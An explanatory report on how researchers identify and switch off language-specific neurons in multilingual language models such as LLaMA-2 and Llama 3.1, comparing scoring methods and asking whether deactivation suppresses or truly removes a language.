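# Removing one human language from a multilingual model by switching off its neurons

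## What does it mean to remove a language by switching off neurons?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that handles many human languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Although nobody assigns parts of the network to particular languages, researchers who record its activity find small units, called neurons, that are active mostly on text in one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, switched off small groups of these neurons in Meta's LLaMA-2 and several other open models. The models became much worse at the matching language, while their performance in most other languages fell far less.

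Saying that a language has been cut out of a model combines several claims. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition of a language-specific neuron, one that activates predominantly for a single language, and adds a class of neurons specific to several languages. Both labels describe when a neuron is active. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that much earlier work confused a neuron's preference for a language with its importance to the model's ability in that language. A neuron might fire on every Vietnamese sentence even though the model could handle Vietnamese perfectly well without it. Testing whether the model needs the neuron requires switching it off and checking how well the model still handles Vietnamese.

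### What one neuron does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it produces text by picking one token at a time.

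Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. For example, the vector for "bank" takes in a weighted sum of the vectors for earlier tokens, so it can be different after "river" than after "loan". The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, 2020). Both parts add their results to a running vector, which Jurafsky and Martin call the residual stream.

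The neurons sit in the feed-forward layer. Most recent models use a gated version of it, which goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among its adopters. The formula is

h = (act(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃)W₂

x is the incoming vector for one token, and W₁, W₃ and W₂ are tables of trained weights. Multiplying x by W₁ and by W₃ gives two longer lists of numbers, each with one entry per neuron. The function act lets positive entries through and pushes negative ones to zero or near it. ⊗ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so the first list acts as a gate on the second. Multiplying the result by W₂ brings it back to the length of x and gives h, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

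One neuron consists of one column of W₁, the matching column of W₃ and the matching row of W₂. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-weight version.

The last step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron: the neuron's current value times an output vector that training has fixed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes this sum out for the older, ungated layer, and it holds for the gated one too. Take an invented layer with three neurons and vectors of only two numbers, processing one Spanish token:

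| Neuron | Gate, act(xW₁) | xW₃ | Value (product) | Output vector (row of W₂) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The three contributions add up to (2, 1). Setting neuron A to zero changes the output to (−1, 1). Within this layer, the output loses exactly A's contribution, (3, 0), and the contributions of B and C don't change. But later layers now receive a different vector and may respond to it differently, so the table doesn't show how much the final prediction is damaged.

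Now suppose that A's gate value is 0 on an English token. A contributes nothing there, so switching it off doesn't affect the model's English. The hope of removing one language without harming others depends on this. In practice, the gate value is only approximately zero. LLaMA's gate function gives about −0.27 for an input of −1, and Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active only when its gate value exceeds zero. A neuron counted as inactive on English can therefore still contribute a little to English.

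### Switching neurons off and measuring the damage

Deactivating a neuron means fixing its output at a constant, usually zero, while the model runs. A researcher can do this with a mask, a few lines of code that overwrite the neuron's output on every run. The mask doesn't change the weights, so deleting it restores the original model. Alternatively, the researcher can set the neuron's weights to zero and save the modified model.

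The masked model and the model with zeroed weights give the same output for any input text, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them, but further training can. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, the training procedure computes an adjustment of zero for each, so the neuron stays inactive and the model has to rebuild the ability elsewhere. If only the outgoing weights in W₂ are zero, the neuron still responds to the same inputs as before, and training can reconnect it. Neither operation changes the attention weights or the vocabulary, so a model with its Korean neurons switched off still has every Korean token and its vector.

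The most common measure of the damage is perplexity. The researcher runs the model over a real text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm of each probability, which is the loss on that token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it. For three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

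exp((0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3) = exp(1.39) ≈ 4

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If deactivation lowers the three probabilities to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, perplexity rises to 20. Perplexity also depends on how the model's tokenizer splits the text, and it may split Vietnamese into smaller pieces than English. A perplexity of 8 in one language and 6 in another is therefore weak evidence of which language the model handles better. Perplexity is useful for comparing the model's performance in the same language before and after deactivation.

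Any damage to a network may hurt it somewhat, so these experiments need a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 translated open-ended questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. The Chinese answers scored 4.30 with the model intact, 4.18 with random neurons off and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons off. Switching off random neurons raised the Indonesian score from 4.16 to 4.42, which suggests that differences of a quarter of a point are noise, but the drop in Chinese with the Chinese neurons off was seven times as large.

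The random control is weaker than it looks, though, because the study selected only neurons that fire unusually often in at least one language, and most random neurons don't. Some of the gap between 4.18 and 2.46 could therefore come from switching off neurons that fire often, whatever their language. A fairer comparison is to switch off neurons selected the same way for another language. Switching off the French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score to between 3.21 and 3.93. So neurons that fire often do matter more than random ones, but the Chinese neurons matter most for Chinese.

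### Why a language makes a good test

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from people who want to remove something else from a model, such as knowledge that helps in building weapons. Text containing that kind of knowledge is hard to identify accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was relevant. Telling Spanish from English is far easier. When the same researchers built a model with a part meant for later removal, they first tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew the correct label of every text.

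Languages also allow parallel tests, in which the same content appears in each language. For *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated a set of English questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. If a model answers a question in German but fails it in Turkish, the question's difficulty can't explain the gap, though a poor translation might. The languages that the researcher isn't trying to remove also serve as controls for the target language. The right control for "knowledge of dangerous biology" is much less obvious, because ordinary biology overlaps with it and cooking is too unrelated to show much.

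The test may make the methods look a little better than they are. Shilov and colleagues note that their Spanish text contains many tokens that never occur in the English text. An ability that shares its whole vocabulary with harmless material could be harder to isolate.

With a target language and its controls in place, an experimenter can measure four things.

The first thing to measure is the loss in the target language, in both writing and understanding, since a model could lose one and keep the other. The second is the damage to other languages. Both are needed to judge selectivity, which is how much more the target language is damaged than the rest. If perplexity rises from 4 to 20 in Spanish but also from 4 to 18 in French, the removal is barely selective. Le and Li, working with English, Chinese and Vietnamese, describe the pattern they found as selective but not exclusive, meaning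 that the target language takes most of the damage and the others take some.

The experimenter has to measure damage to shared reasoning separately. Tang and colleagues suppose that the lowest layers convert text from every language into a common form, the middle layers work on that form, and the top layers turn the result back into words of a particular language. If they are right, switching off neurons near the two ends could remove a language without harming arithmetic. A test in the target language cannot show whether arithmetic survived, because a model that garbles Spanish will fail a Spanish arithmetic problem even if it can still add. The experimenter also has to pose the same problem in a control language.

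Finally, the experimenter trains the altered model on text in the target language, a process called relearning, and measures how much training it takes to restore the ability.

### Suppression and removal

How quickly the model regains the language matters because poor output can mean that the ability was either suppressed or removed. If it was suppressed, the model still holds much of it and regains it quickly, whereas a model that has lost the ability has to learn it again, about as slowly as a comparable model that never had it.

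Other papers define successful removal differently. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning, the deliberate erasure of something a model has learned, as successful when the model behaves like one retrained without the relevant data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also requires that the model's internal representations no longer contain the information. It gives a lower, intermediate grade to knowledge that is weakened but still present.

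An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gives a strong reason not to judge removal by behaviour alone. They trained a model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on only the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on English and Korean text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had lost Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it significantly faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the oracle in the same way, learned Korean at close to the oracle's pace. The likely explanation is that the bilingual model's weights still carried Korean in some form that its outputs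 did not reveal.

Lee and colleagues changed the model by further training rather than by switching off neurons, but their result still sets the standard of evidence for experiments that do switch neurons off. If a model can imitate ignorance perfectly while its knowledge is only suppressed, then high perplexity in Korean cannot establish that Korean was removed.

In the definition, a "comparable" model should be one of the same size and design, trained on the same text minus the target language. An untrained network is the wrong standard because even a model that has learned only English should learn Korean faster than an untrained network would. It presumably has some general ability to follow a sentence and some knowledge of the world that Korean text is also about. Training the comparison model costs roughly as much as training the original, so the exact comparison is practical for small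 models and very expensive for large ones.

Masking neurons probably suppresses a language rather than removing it. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, observes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights, and it classes methods that intervene in a model's hidden states among those that aim only to suppress. Masking is one such method. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning by further training can create neurons that hide the target knowledge, so that retraining brings it back. Masking creates no such neurons, so if a language returns quickly after masking, the more likely cause is that the untouched weights already held much of it.

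### Losing a language and forgetting a fact

Losing a language is also different from forgetting a fact learned in that language, and the published work on "multilingual unlearning" mostly concerns facts. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, invented facts about authors in English, then trained it to reply that it did not know the answers for a few of those authors. Its score on the English questions about them fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100. The model kept its English, and its answers about the other authors barely changed.

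Facts are not confined to the language in which the model learned them, either. In another run, the same researchers taught the model the facts in Turkish, and it then scored 99 on the Turkish questions but only 11 on the English ones. Unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points.

They also found the reverse case, in which the model has the fact but fails at the language. After learning the facts in English, the model scored 11 on questions in German. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, the score rose by 61 points. The model had evidently understood the questions and found the facts, but had trouble producing the answers in German. A model with its German neurons switched off might fail a German quiz for the same reason, so a low score alone cannot show whether the model has lost the facts, its comprehension of German, or only its ability to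 write German.

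## How are the neurons of one language found?

Finding a language's neurons requires no training. A researcher runs the trained model on text in several languages, measures something about each neuron, computes a score from that measurement and keeps the neurons with the most extreme scores. The published methods differ mostly in what they measure: how often a neuron fires, which values it takes, or how much the computation would change without it. Two reasonable choices of measurement can produce lists for the same language with few neurons in common.

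### LAPE: how often a neuron fires

Much of the later work either uses LAPE, which stands for language activation probability entropy, or compares itself with it. Tang and colleagues start by running the model over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For every neuron they count the share of tokens on which its gate value is above zero. This share is the neuron's activation probability, pₖ for language k. They divide each probability by the sum over all n languages, which gives shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy of those shares:

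p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −(p′₁ ln p′₁ + p′₂ ln p′₂ + … + p′ₙ ln p′ₙ)

Entropy measures how even the shares are. It is 0 if a neuron fires for one language only, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if the neuron fires equally often for all of them. Here are four invented neurons in a model with three languages:

| Neuron | Spanish rate | English rate | Chinese rate | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
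| D | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Neuron D's rates add up to 0.66, so its shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The large share contributes 0.09 to the entropy and each small share contributes 0.14, for a total of 0.37.

Neuron E fires a tenth as often as D but gets the same score, because dividing by the sum removes the overall firing rate. But a neuron that doesn't fire on 94 percent of Spanish tokens may matter little to Spanish, and for neurons that fire even less often, the shares are mostly noise. Tang and colleagues therefore require a minimum firing rate as well as a score in the lowest 1 percent. They set the minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, so D passes and E fails.

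The threshold also determines which languages a neuron is assigned to. A neuron counts as Spanish if its Spanish rate exceeds the threshold. If G's score is low enough to make the list, G counts as both Spanish and Chinese, because its rates for both languages exceed the threshold.

This rule favours neurons that respond to a language in general over neurons that handle a rare but necessary part of it. Suppose a neuron responds only to Spanish subjunctive endings, fires on 2 percent of Spanish tokens and never fires in English or Chinese. Its LAPE is 0, the best possible score, but the threshold still excludes it.

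A 2026 revision by Zhang and colleagues, which *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses as a baseline, scores each neuron by its entropy minus λ times its highest firing rate. With λ = 0.341, the value for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, neuron D would score 0.16 and neuron E 0.35, so they would no longer tie.

### Why the choice of languages changes the result

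LAPE is meaningless for a single language. With only Spanish text, every neuron that fires at all has a share of 1 and an entropy of 0. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is always relative to the languages being compared.

If neuron D also fires on 60 percent of Portuguese tokens, a researcher who compares only Spanish, English and Chinese won't find out. D scores 0.37 and looks like a Spanish neuron. If the researcher adds Portuguese, the four shares become 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02, and D's score rises to 0.88. The model hasn't changed, but D may now drop out of the lowest 1 percent. If it stays in, it is labeled as both Spanish and Portuguese.

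Adding a language can also shrink the Spanish set indirectly, because all the languages share the 1 percent quota. If the new language has many neurons that fire for it alone, perhaps because it has its own script, they can displace Spanish neurons from the list, even though those neurons respond to Spanish as before.

Because the neurons LAPE finds depend on which languages are compared, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran it on two sets of languages. The first was the original seven (English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese), and the second was English with nine languages of India. A "Hindi neuron" found with the second set responds more to Hindi than to Marathi or Urdu, but one found with a set that has no other South Asian language might respond to all of them.

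### Looking at values as well as firing rates

LAPE records only whether a neuron is active on each token. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) used the neuron's output values instead and treated every neuron as a possible detector of one language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average. If the French texts rank highest, the neuron is a good French detector.

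The score is average precision. At each French text in the ranking, one calculates the fraction of texts up to and including that one that are French, then averages these fractions. For five texts in the order French, English, French, German, Chinese, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron that ranks every French text above all the others scores 1. A neuron whose values are unrelated to French scores about 0.17 in the real data, since a sixth of the texts are French.

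Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest-scoring neurons also identify French, because they take lower values on it than on anything else. The researchers fixed the chosen neurons at their typical values for a language, gave the model no prompt and counted how often it wrote in that language. With no neurons fixed, the 1.7-billion-weight version of BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model, wrote Chinese in 6 of 100 texts. It did so once with the 1,000 highest-scoring Chinese neurons fixed, and 89 times with the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones fixed. For German, the result was reversed. The same model wrote German in 60 texts with the highest-scoring neurons fixed and in none with the lowest-scoring ones fixed. So a search limited to neurons that become more active on the target language can miss most of what controls the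 model's output in that language.

Mondal and colleagues also object to treating negative values as silence, and they wanted a score that does not depend on the other languages in the comparison. Their alternative, Activation Probability 90p, asks how often a neuron's value h exceeds a 90th percentile P₉₀ on text in one language:

r = share of cases with h > P₉₀

They rank the neurons by r and keep the top ones. The printed formula takes the percentile from the neuron's own values in that language, but they cannot have done exactly this. Any neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile about 10 percent of the time, so every neuron would score about 0.1. They refer to the "overall activation distribution", which suggests they used one cut-off for many neurons.

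Even on this reading, the method has problems. The 90th percentiles that Mondal and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 lie between 0.14 and 0.17, depending on the language. These cut-offs are stricter than LAPE's zero and still ignore negative values. The method also doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that fires strongly on all text is listed for every language. Tang and colleagues had tried a similar rule, which selected any neuron that fires on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens. Switching off those neurons caused damage with no clear connection to the language.

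The distribution-aware method of September 2026 keeps the comparison and uses the whole range of values. For each neuron and language, its developers build a histogram of the gate values. Then they compute how much the histograms of each pair of languages overlap:

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the probability density of the value v on text in language k, whereas LAPE's pₖ is a single firing rate. The overlap is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms that share no values. Suppose a neuron's values fall into three bins in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on Spanish text, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on French text. The smaller proportions in each bin are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to an overlap of 0.4.

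The method next divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set. The neuron qualifies if the largest overlap between the groups is below a cut-off τ. It is a single-language neuron if its set has one language and a multi-language neuron if its set has two or three. In the main experiments, τ is the first percentile of the overlap scores across all neurons.

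The distribution-aware method finds neurons that LAPE cannot. Suppose a neuron's gate is positive on every token of every language, with values around 3 on Spanish and around 1 elsewhere. Its firing rate is 1 for every language, so its entropy is at the maximum and LAPE ranks it last. The distribution-aware method selects it because its Spanish histogram barely overlaps the others. The same is true of a neuron whose gate is always negative but lower on Spanish.

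The method assumes that a neuron belongs to the smaller group of languages, which is natural when the split is one against six but less so when it is three against four. Like LAPE, it also depends on which languages are included. Without Japanese, it would have classified a neuron that responds to both Chinese and Japanese as a Chinese neuron.

### Measuring what a neuron changes

All the scores so far describe a neuron's activity, which does not show whether the model depends on that neuron. Some methods estimate the neuron's effect instead.

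Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, compare a layer's output with and without the neuron. Their method is called Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND. For a neuron N and a document c, the importance is

Imp(N | c) = ‖layer output without N − layer output with N‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Testing every neuron separately would take one run per neuron. For feed-forward neurons there is a shortcut: the layer's output loses exactly the neuron's contribution, so the importance is the length of that contribution. In the invented layer of the previous section, neurons A, B and C contributed (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), which gives importances of 3, 2 and 1.4. C gets credit although its value is negative.

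Zhao and colleagues define a neuron more broadly than this report usually does, as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. Attention computes a raw score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. To approximate the importance of a column in the matrix used to compute those scores, they measure how much the weights shift when the column is removed. None of the other methods here is designed to test whether a language depends on particular parts of attention.

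PLND selects a neuron for French if its importance is at least ε, a preset threshold, on every document of a French collection. This condition doesn't compare French with other languages, so a neuron that is important for all text would be selected for every language. The researchers therefore had to check afterwards whether the chosen neurons were specific to French. They found limited overlap between the English neurons and those of other languages in two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral. Switching off the selected neurons ruined the models' summaries, while switching off the same number of random neurons made no difference. Requiring a neuron to be important on every document also tends to exclude specialised neurons, much as LAPE's threshold does.

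A change in one layer's output may never reach the prediction, because later layers can compensate. CRANE, the method of Le and Li, starts from the prediction and works backwards. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's score for an output and distributes it over the units that produced it, layer by layer. Roughly, each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If a score of 8 is the sum of contributions of 6, 3 and −1, these are the three shares. The rules for attention and other non-linear steps are more complicated, but they all preserve the total from one layer l to the one below:

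ΣR⁽ˡ⁾ = ΣR⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Le and Li add up a neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text, which gives one number per text. Over many texts in one language, these numbers form a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and CRANE scores the neuron by its kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values and most have values close together, because the fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean. Le and Li look for neurons that score high on the target language and low on the others. They normalise the scores within each layer and select neurons above a fixed threshold.

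Kurtosis is a strange choice for finding the neurons a model needs for a language, because a neuron that contributes heavily and evenly to every Vietnamese text would tend to score low. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. If its relevance is 1 on half the texts and 0 on the other half, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. Kurtosis also ignores scale, as LAPE does, so dividing all of a neuron's relevance values by ten doesn't change its score. Le and Li present kurtosis as one possible statistic for choosing candidates, and they rely on masking the chosen neurons to find out whether the model needs them.

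### How many neurons belong to a language?

In the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among 2.29 million, a total determined by their choice to keep the lowest 1 percent. The other methods involve similar choices. Kojima and colleagues take 2,000 neurons per language regardless of model size. They also count 1.36 million units in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, where Tang and colleagues count 352,000, so the "neurons" Kojima and colleagues count must include units outside the usual feed-forward ones. PLND's threshold selects around 0.13 percent of an even wider set of units. None of these figures measures how much of a model a language occupies.

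In the large LLaMA-2, English has only 836 selected neurons, while each of the six other languages has between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). These counts add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron is assigned to one and a half languages on average.

English makes up almost 90 percent of LLaMA-2's training text, and Tang and colleagues suggest that such a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Their counts for the 7-billion-weight BLOOM, added up over its layers, only partly fit this explanation. English makes up 34 percent of BLOOM's training text and has 445 neurons, while Indonesian makes up 1.4 percent and has 2,823, which fits. But Vietnamese, at 3 percent, has only 551, fewer than Spanish, which has 918 at 12 percent.

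A different explanation is that neurons useful for English are also active on other languages. Tang and colleagues found that, inside LLaMA-2, sentences in other languages align better with English than with any other language. If the model handles French partly with its English neurons, those neurons are also active on French text, so LAPE does not classify them as English.

The count also depends on what the method can detect. The following numbers come from the distribution-aware paper's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same seven languages for both methods:

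| Method | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 61 | 715 | 822 | 619 | 442 | 1,057 | 871 |
| Distribution-aware, single-language neurons | 188 | 27 | 780 | 616 | 199 | 915 | 247 |

The number of neurons found for English triples. About 70 percent of the 188 English neurons have a negative average value on English text, so a method that looks for frequent positive values will usually miss them. Zero can also be a poor value for deactivating these neurons, because they are already near zero on English text. Setting them to zero changes little, whereas setting them to their average value on other languages badly harms the model's English.

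The number of neurons classified as specific to Chinese falls from 715 to 27 with the distribution-aware method. This method classifies 93 percent of the neurons it associates with Chinese as multi-language neurons, most of them shared only with Japanese. Because the two methods classify these shared neurons differently, an experimenter who wants to remove Chinese from this model has to decide whether to count them as Chinese.

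### Where the neurons lie

The early studies found language-specific neurons mostly in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA-2, whose 70-billion-weight version has about 7,000 such neurons in the second of its 80 layers, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues used a different score and found the same pattern in XGLM (another multilingual model), BLOOM and LLaMA-2.

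Both groups explain the pattern by supposing that the model converts each language into a common form and back, which would require neurons for each language in the early and late layers. As evidence for this, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared its internal vectors. The vectors for different languages became more alike in the early layers and less alike again towards the end, whereas the neuron counts fell and then rose.

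The detailed counts are less tidy. Tang and colleagues published them layer by layer, and Mondal and colleagues did the same for Llama 3.1 in 2025. Adding them up gives the following shares, where a neuron with two languages counts twice:

| Model | Layers | LAPE neurons in the first two layers | LAPE neurons in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 32 | 26% | 40% |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion weights | 80 | 22% | 44% |
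| BLOOM, 7 billion weights | 30 | 0% | 97% (last eight layers) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 32 | under 1% | 68% |

The two-ended pattern holds for LLaMA-2 but not for models in general. BLOOM does not show it under LAPE, even in the study that made the pattern well known. Llama 3.1 does not show it either, although it has as many layers as the smaller LLaMA-2 and Mondal and colleagues used the same method and the same seven languages. Their other model, Mistral Nemo, has no language-specific neurons in its first layer and almost none in its second.

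One possible reason is vocabulary size. LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 tokens, so it splits much non-English text into single characters or even bytes, and its first layers may have to reassemble the words. BLOOM, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo have vocabularies at least four times as large. This is a guess. Kojima and colleagues found language-specific neurons in BLOOM's first layers, which is evidence against it, although their scoring method or wider definition of a neuron might explain the difference.

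Using PLND on Mistral, Zhao and colleagues found that language-specific neurons become scarcer in the middle layers only within attention. In the feed-forward layers, the only place LAPE searches, the number stays about the same from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that the model reasons mostly in English, using attention, while its feed-forward layers supply knowledge from many languages throughout. That interpretation goes well beyond the counts, but the counts do conflict with the idea that the middle of a model has hardly any neurons that matter for particular languages. If a neuron contributes a lot to every French text but also fires often on English, PLND may select it but LAPE will not.

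If nearly all of a model's Spanish neurons are in the last quarter of its layers, switching them off leaves the layers that first process Spanish text almost unchanged. The model's Spanish writing would then probably suffer more than its comprehension. This is less clear for LLaMA-2, where a quarter of the neurons are at the very start.

### Why two methods can choose different neurons

Mondal and colleagues report that LAPE and their 90th-percentile method choose largely different neurons. The distribution-aware paper makes a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, where LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the new method selects 2,972 single-language neurons. Only 989 neurons are on both lists, so nearly four fifths of LAPE's choices are missing from the new method's list.

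Much of this follows from the definitions. The table below shows how four methods would tend to treat some invented neurons, taking the 90th-percentile method to use one cut-off for all neurons:

| Behaviour of the neuron | LAPE | Average precision (Kojima and colleagues) | 90th percentile | Distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires often on Spanish, rarely on anything else | Spanish | Spanish | Perhaps Spanish | Spanish |
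| Fires strongly and equally on all languages | No | No | Every language | No |
| Always positive, but higher on Spanish | No | Spanish | Perhaps several languages | Spanish |
| Always negative, but lower on Spanish | No | Spanish | No | Spanish |
| Fires often on Chinese and Japanese only | Both | Probably neither | Perhaps both | Chinese–Japanese group |

The last row can be checked against published numbers. When Kojima and colleagues score a neuron for Chinese, Japanese texts count as wrong answers, so a neuron that responds equally to both languages gets a mediocre score for each. In the smallest XGLM, only 27 of the 2,000 Chinese neurons were also Japanese neurons. Tang and colleagues use an entropy score that stays fairly low for a neuron with two languages, and they found an overlap of about 25 percent. The models also differ, but the scoring rules alone would tend to make the overlap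 smaller in the first study and larger in the second.

The methods also differ in which signal they read. LAPE and the distribution-aware method normally use the gate, although a neuron's value is the product of the gate and a second number. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive about a quarter of the time, and the rate varies by language. The product is positive half the time in every language, because the second number can have either sign. When LAPE was applied to the product in the distribution-aware paper's experiments, the firing rates hardly differed between languages, and LAPE lost most of its ability to pick selective neurons. The distribution-aware method lost about 30 percent of that ability. A low LAPE score therefore reflects when a neuron's gate opens much more than what the neuron then adds.

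Two methods can list different neurons for the same language and both be correct. If 5 percent of a model's neurons help with Vietnamese to some degree, and each method selects only a fifth of those, the two lists could overlap very little even though every neuron on them helps with Vietnamese.

The distribution-aware paper has some evidence for this. For each language in turn, it replaced the values of that language's neurons with their averages on the other languages and measured how much the model's loss on the target language rose. The average rise was 0.27 for the neurons that both methods had chosen, 0.30 for those that only the new method had chosen, and 0.10 for those that only LAPE had chosen, which were the largest group. LAPE's list therefore includes many neurons that matter little, and it leaves out nearly 2,000 important ones, which keep running when all the LAPE neurons are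 switched off.

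## How badly does the model write the language afterwards?

Published results range from a slight loss of ability to an almost total one. Some of this variation is real, because researchers switched off different neurons in different models. The rest comes from how they measured the loss, since very different texts can get the same low score.

If a model is asked a question in French while its French neurons are off, it might produce broken text, such as repeated fragments or meaningless strings of characters. It might also answer in fluent English, or still write French but with more mistakes or less content. Broken text and poor French both suggest that the model has lost some of its command of French. A fluent English answer is weaker evidence of that loss, because the model may still be able to write French but have become more likely to start in English.

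The usual measures of written output often fail to tell these outcomes apart:

| Measure | Broken text | Fluent English | Poor French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a French reference text | Near zero | Near zero | Lower than before |
| Software that identifies the language | Unreliable | English | French |
| Quality grade from another model | Low | May stay high | Lower than before |

Perplexity can't be used to detect a switch to English either, because it is measured on real French text, so the model always has the correct French words before it. Perplexity can therefore rise only slightly even if the model answers every French question in English.

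### Lower grades for LLaMA-2

Two experiments from 2024 started this line of work. In one, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2. The test covered Chinese and five other languages, and the neurons switched off for each language made up only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the total. The lowest possible grade is 1, so the last column of the table below gives each drop as a share of the largest drop possible. For Chinese, the grade fell from 4.30 to 2.46, which is (4.30 − 2.46) / (4.30 − 1), or 56 percent.

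| Language | Intact | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 56% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 53% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 60% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 36% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 42% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 55% |

The model lost between a third and three fifths of the points it could lose. It had few to lose because this version of LLaMA-2 is a base model, without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and even intact it scored below 4.5 in every language. These are also early results, and Le and Li later failed to reproduce such strong effects with LAPE neurons.

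One damaged answer shows what a low grade can mean. The model was asked, in Simplified Chinese, to imagine reaching the summit of Mount Everest and to describe the view and its emotions. The intact model replies, also in Simplified Chinese, that it is a climber who has reached the summit and feels excited and proud. With its Chinese neurons off, the model starts with the same first sentence but writes three characters in their Traditional forms, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It then gives an English version of the sentence before returning to Traditional Chinese, with Latin letters in place of two characters of the mountain's name, to write that it feels excited and gratified.

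The grammar in this answer is sound, and a Chinese reader would have little trouble understanding it, although Tang and colleagues call this a severe degradation of the model's Simplified Chinese. The main loss here is a stable preference for one script and one language. This is a single example, and the average of 2.46 probably includes worse answers.

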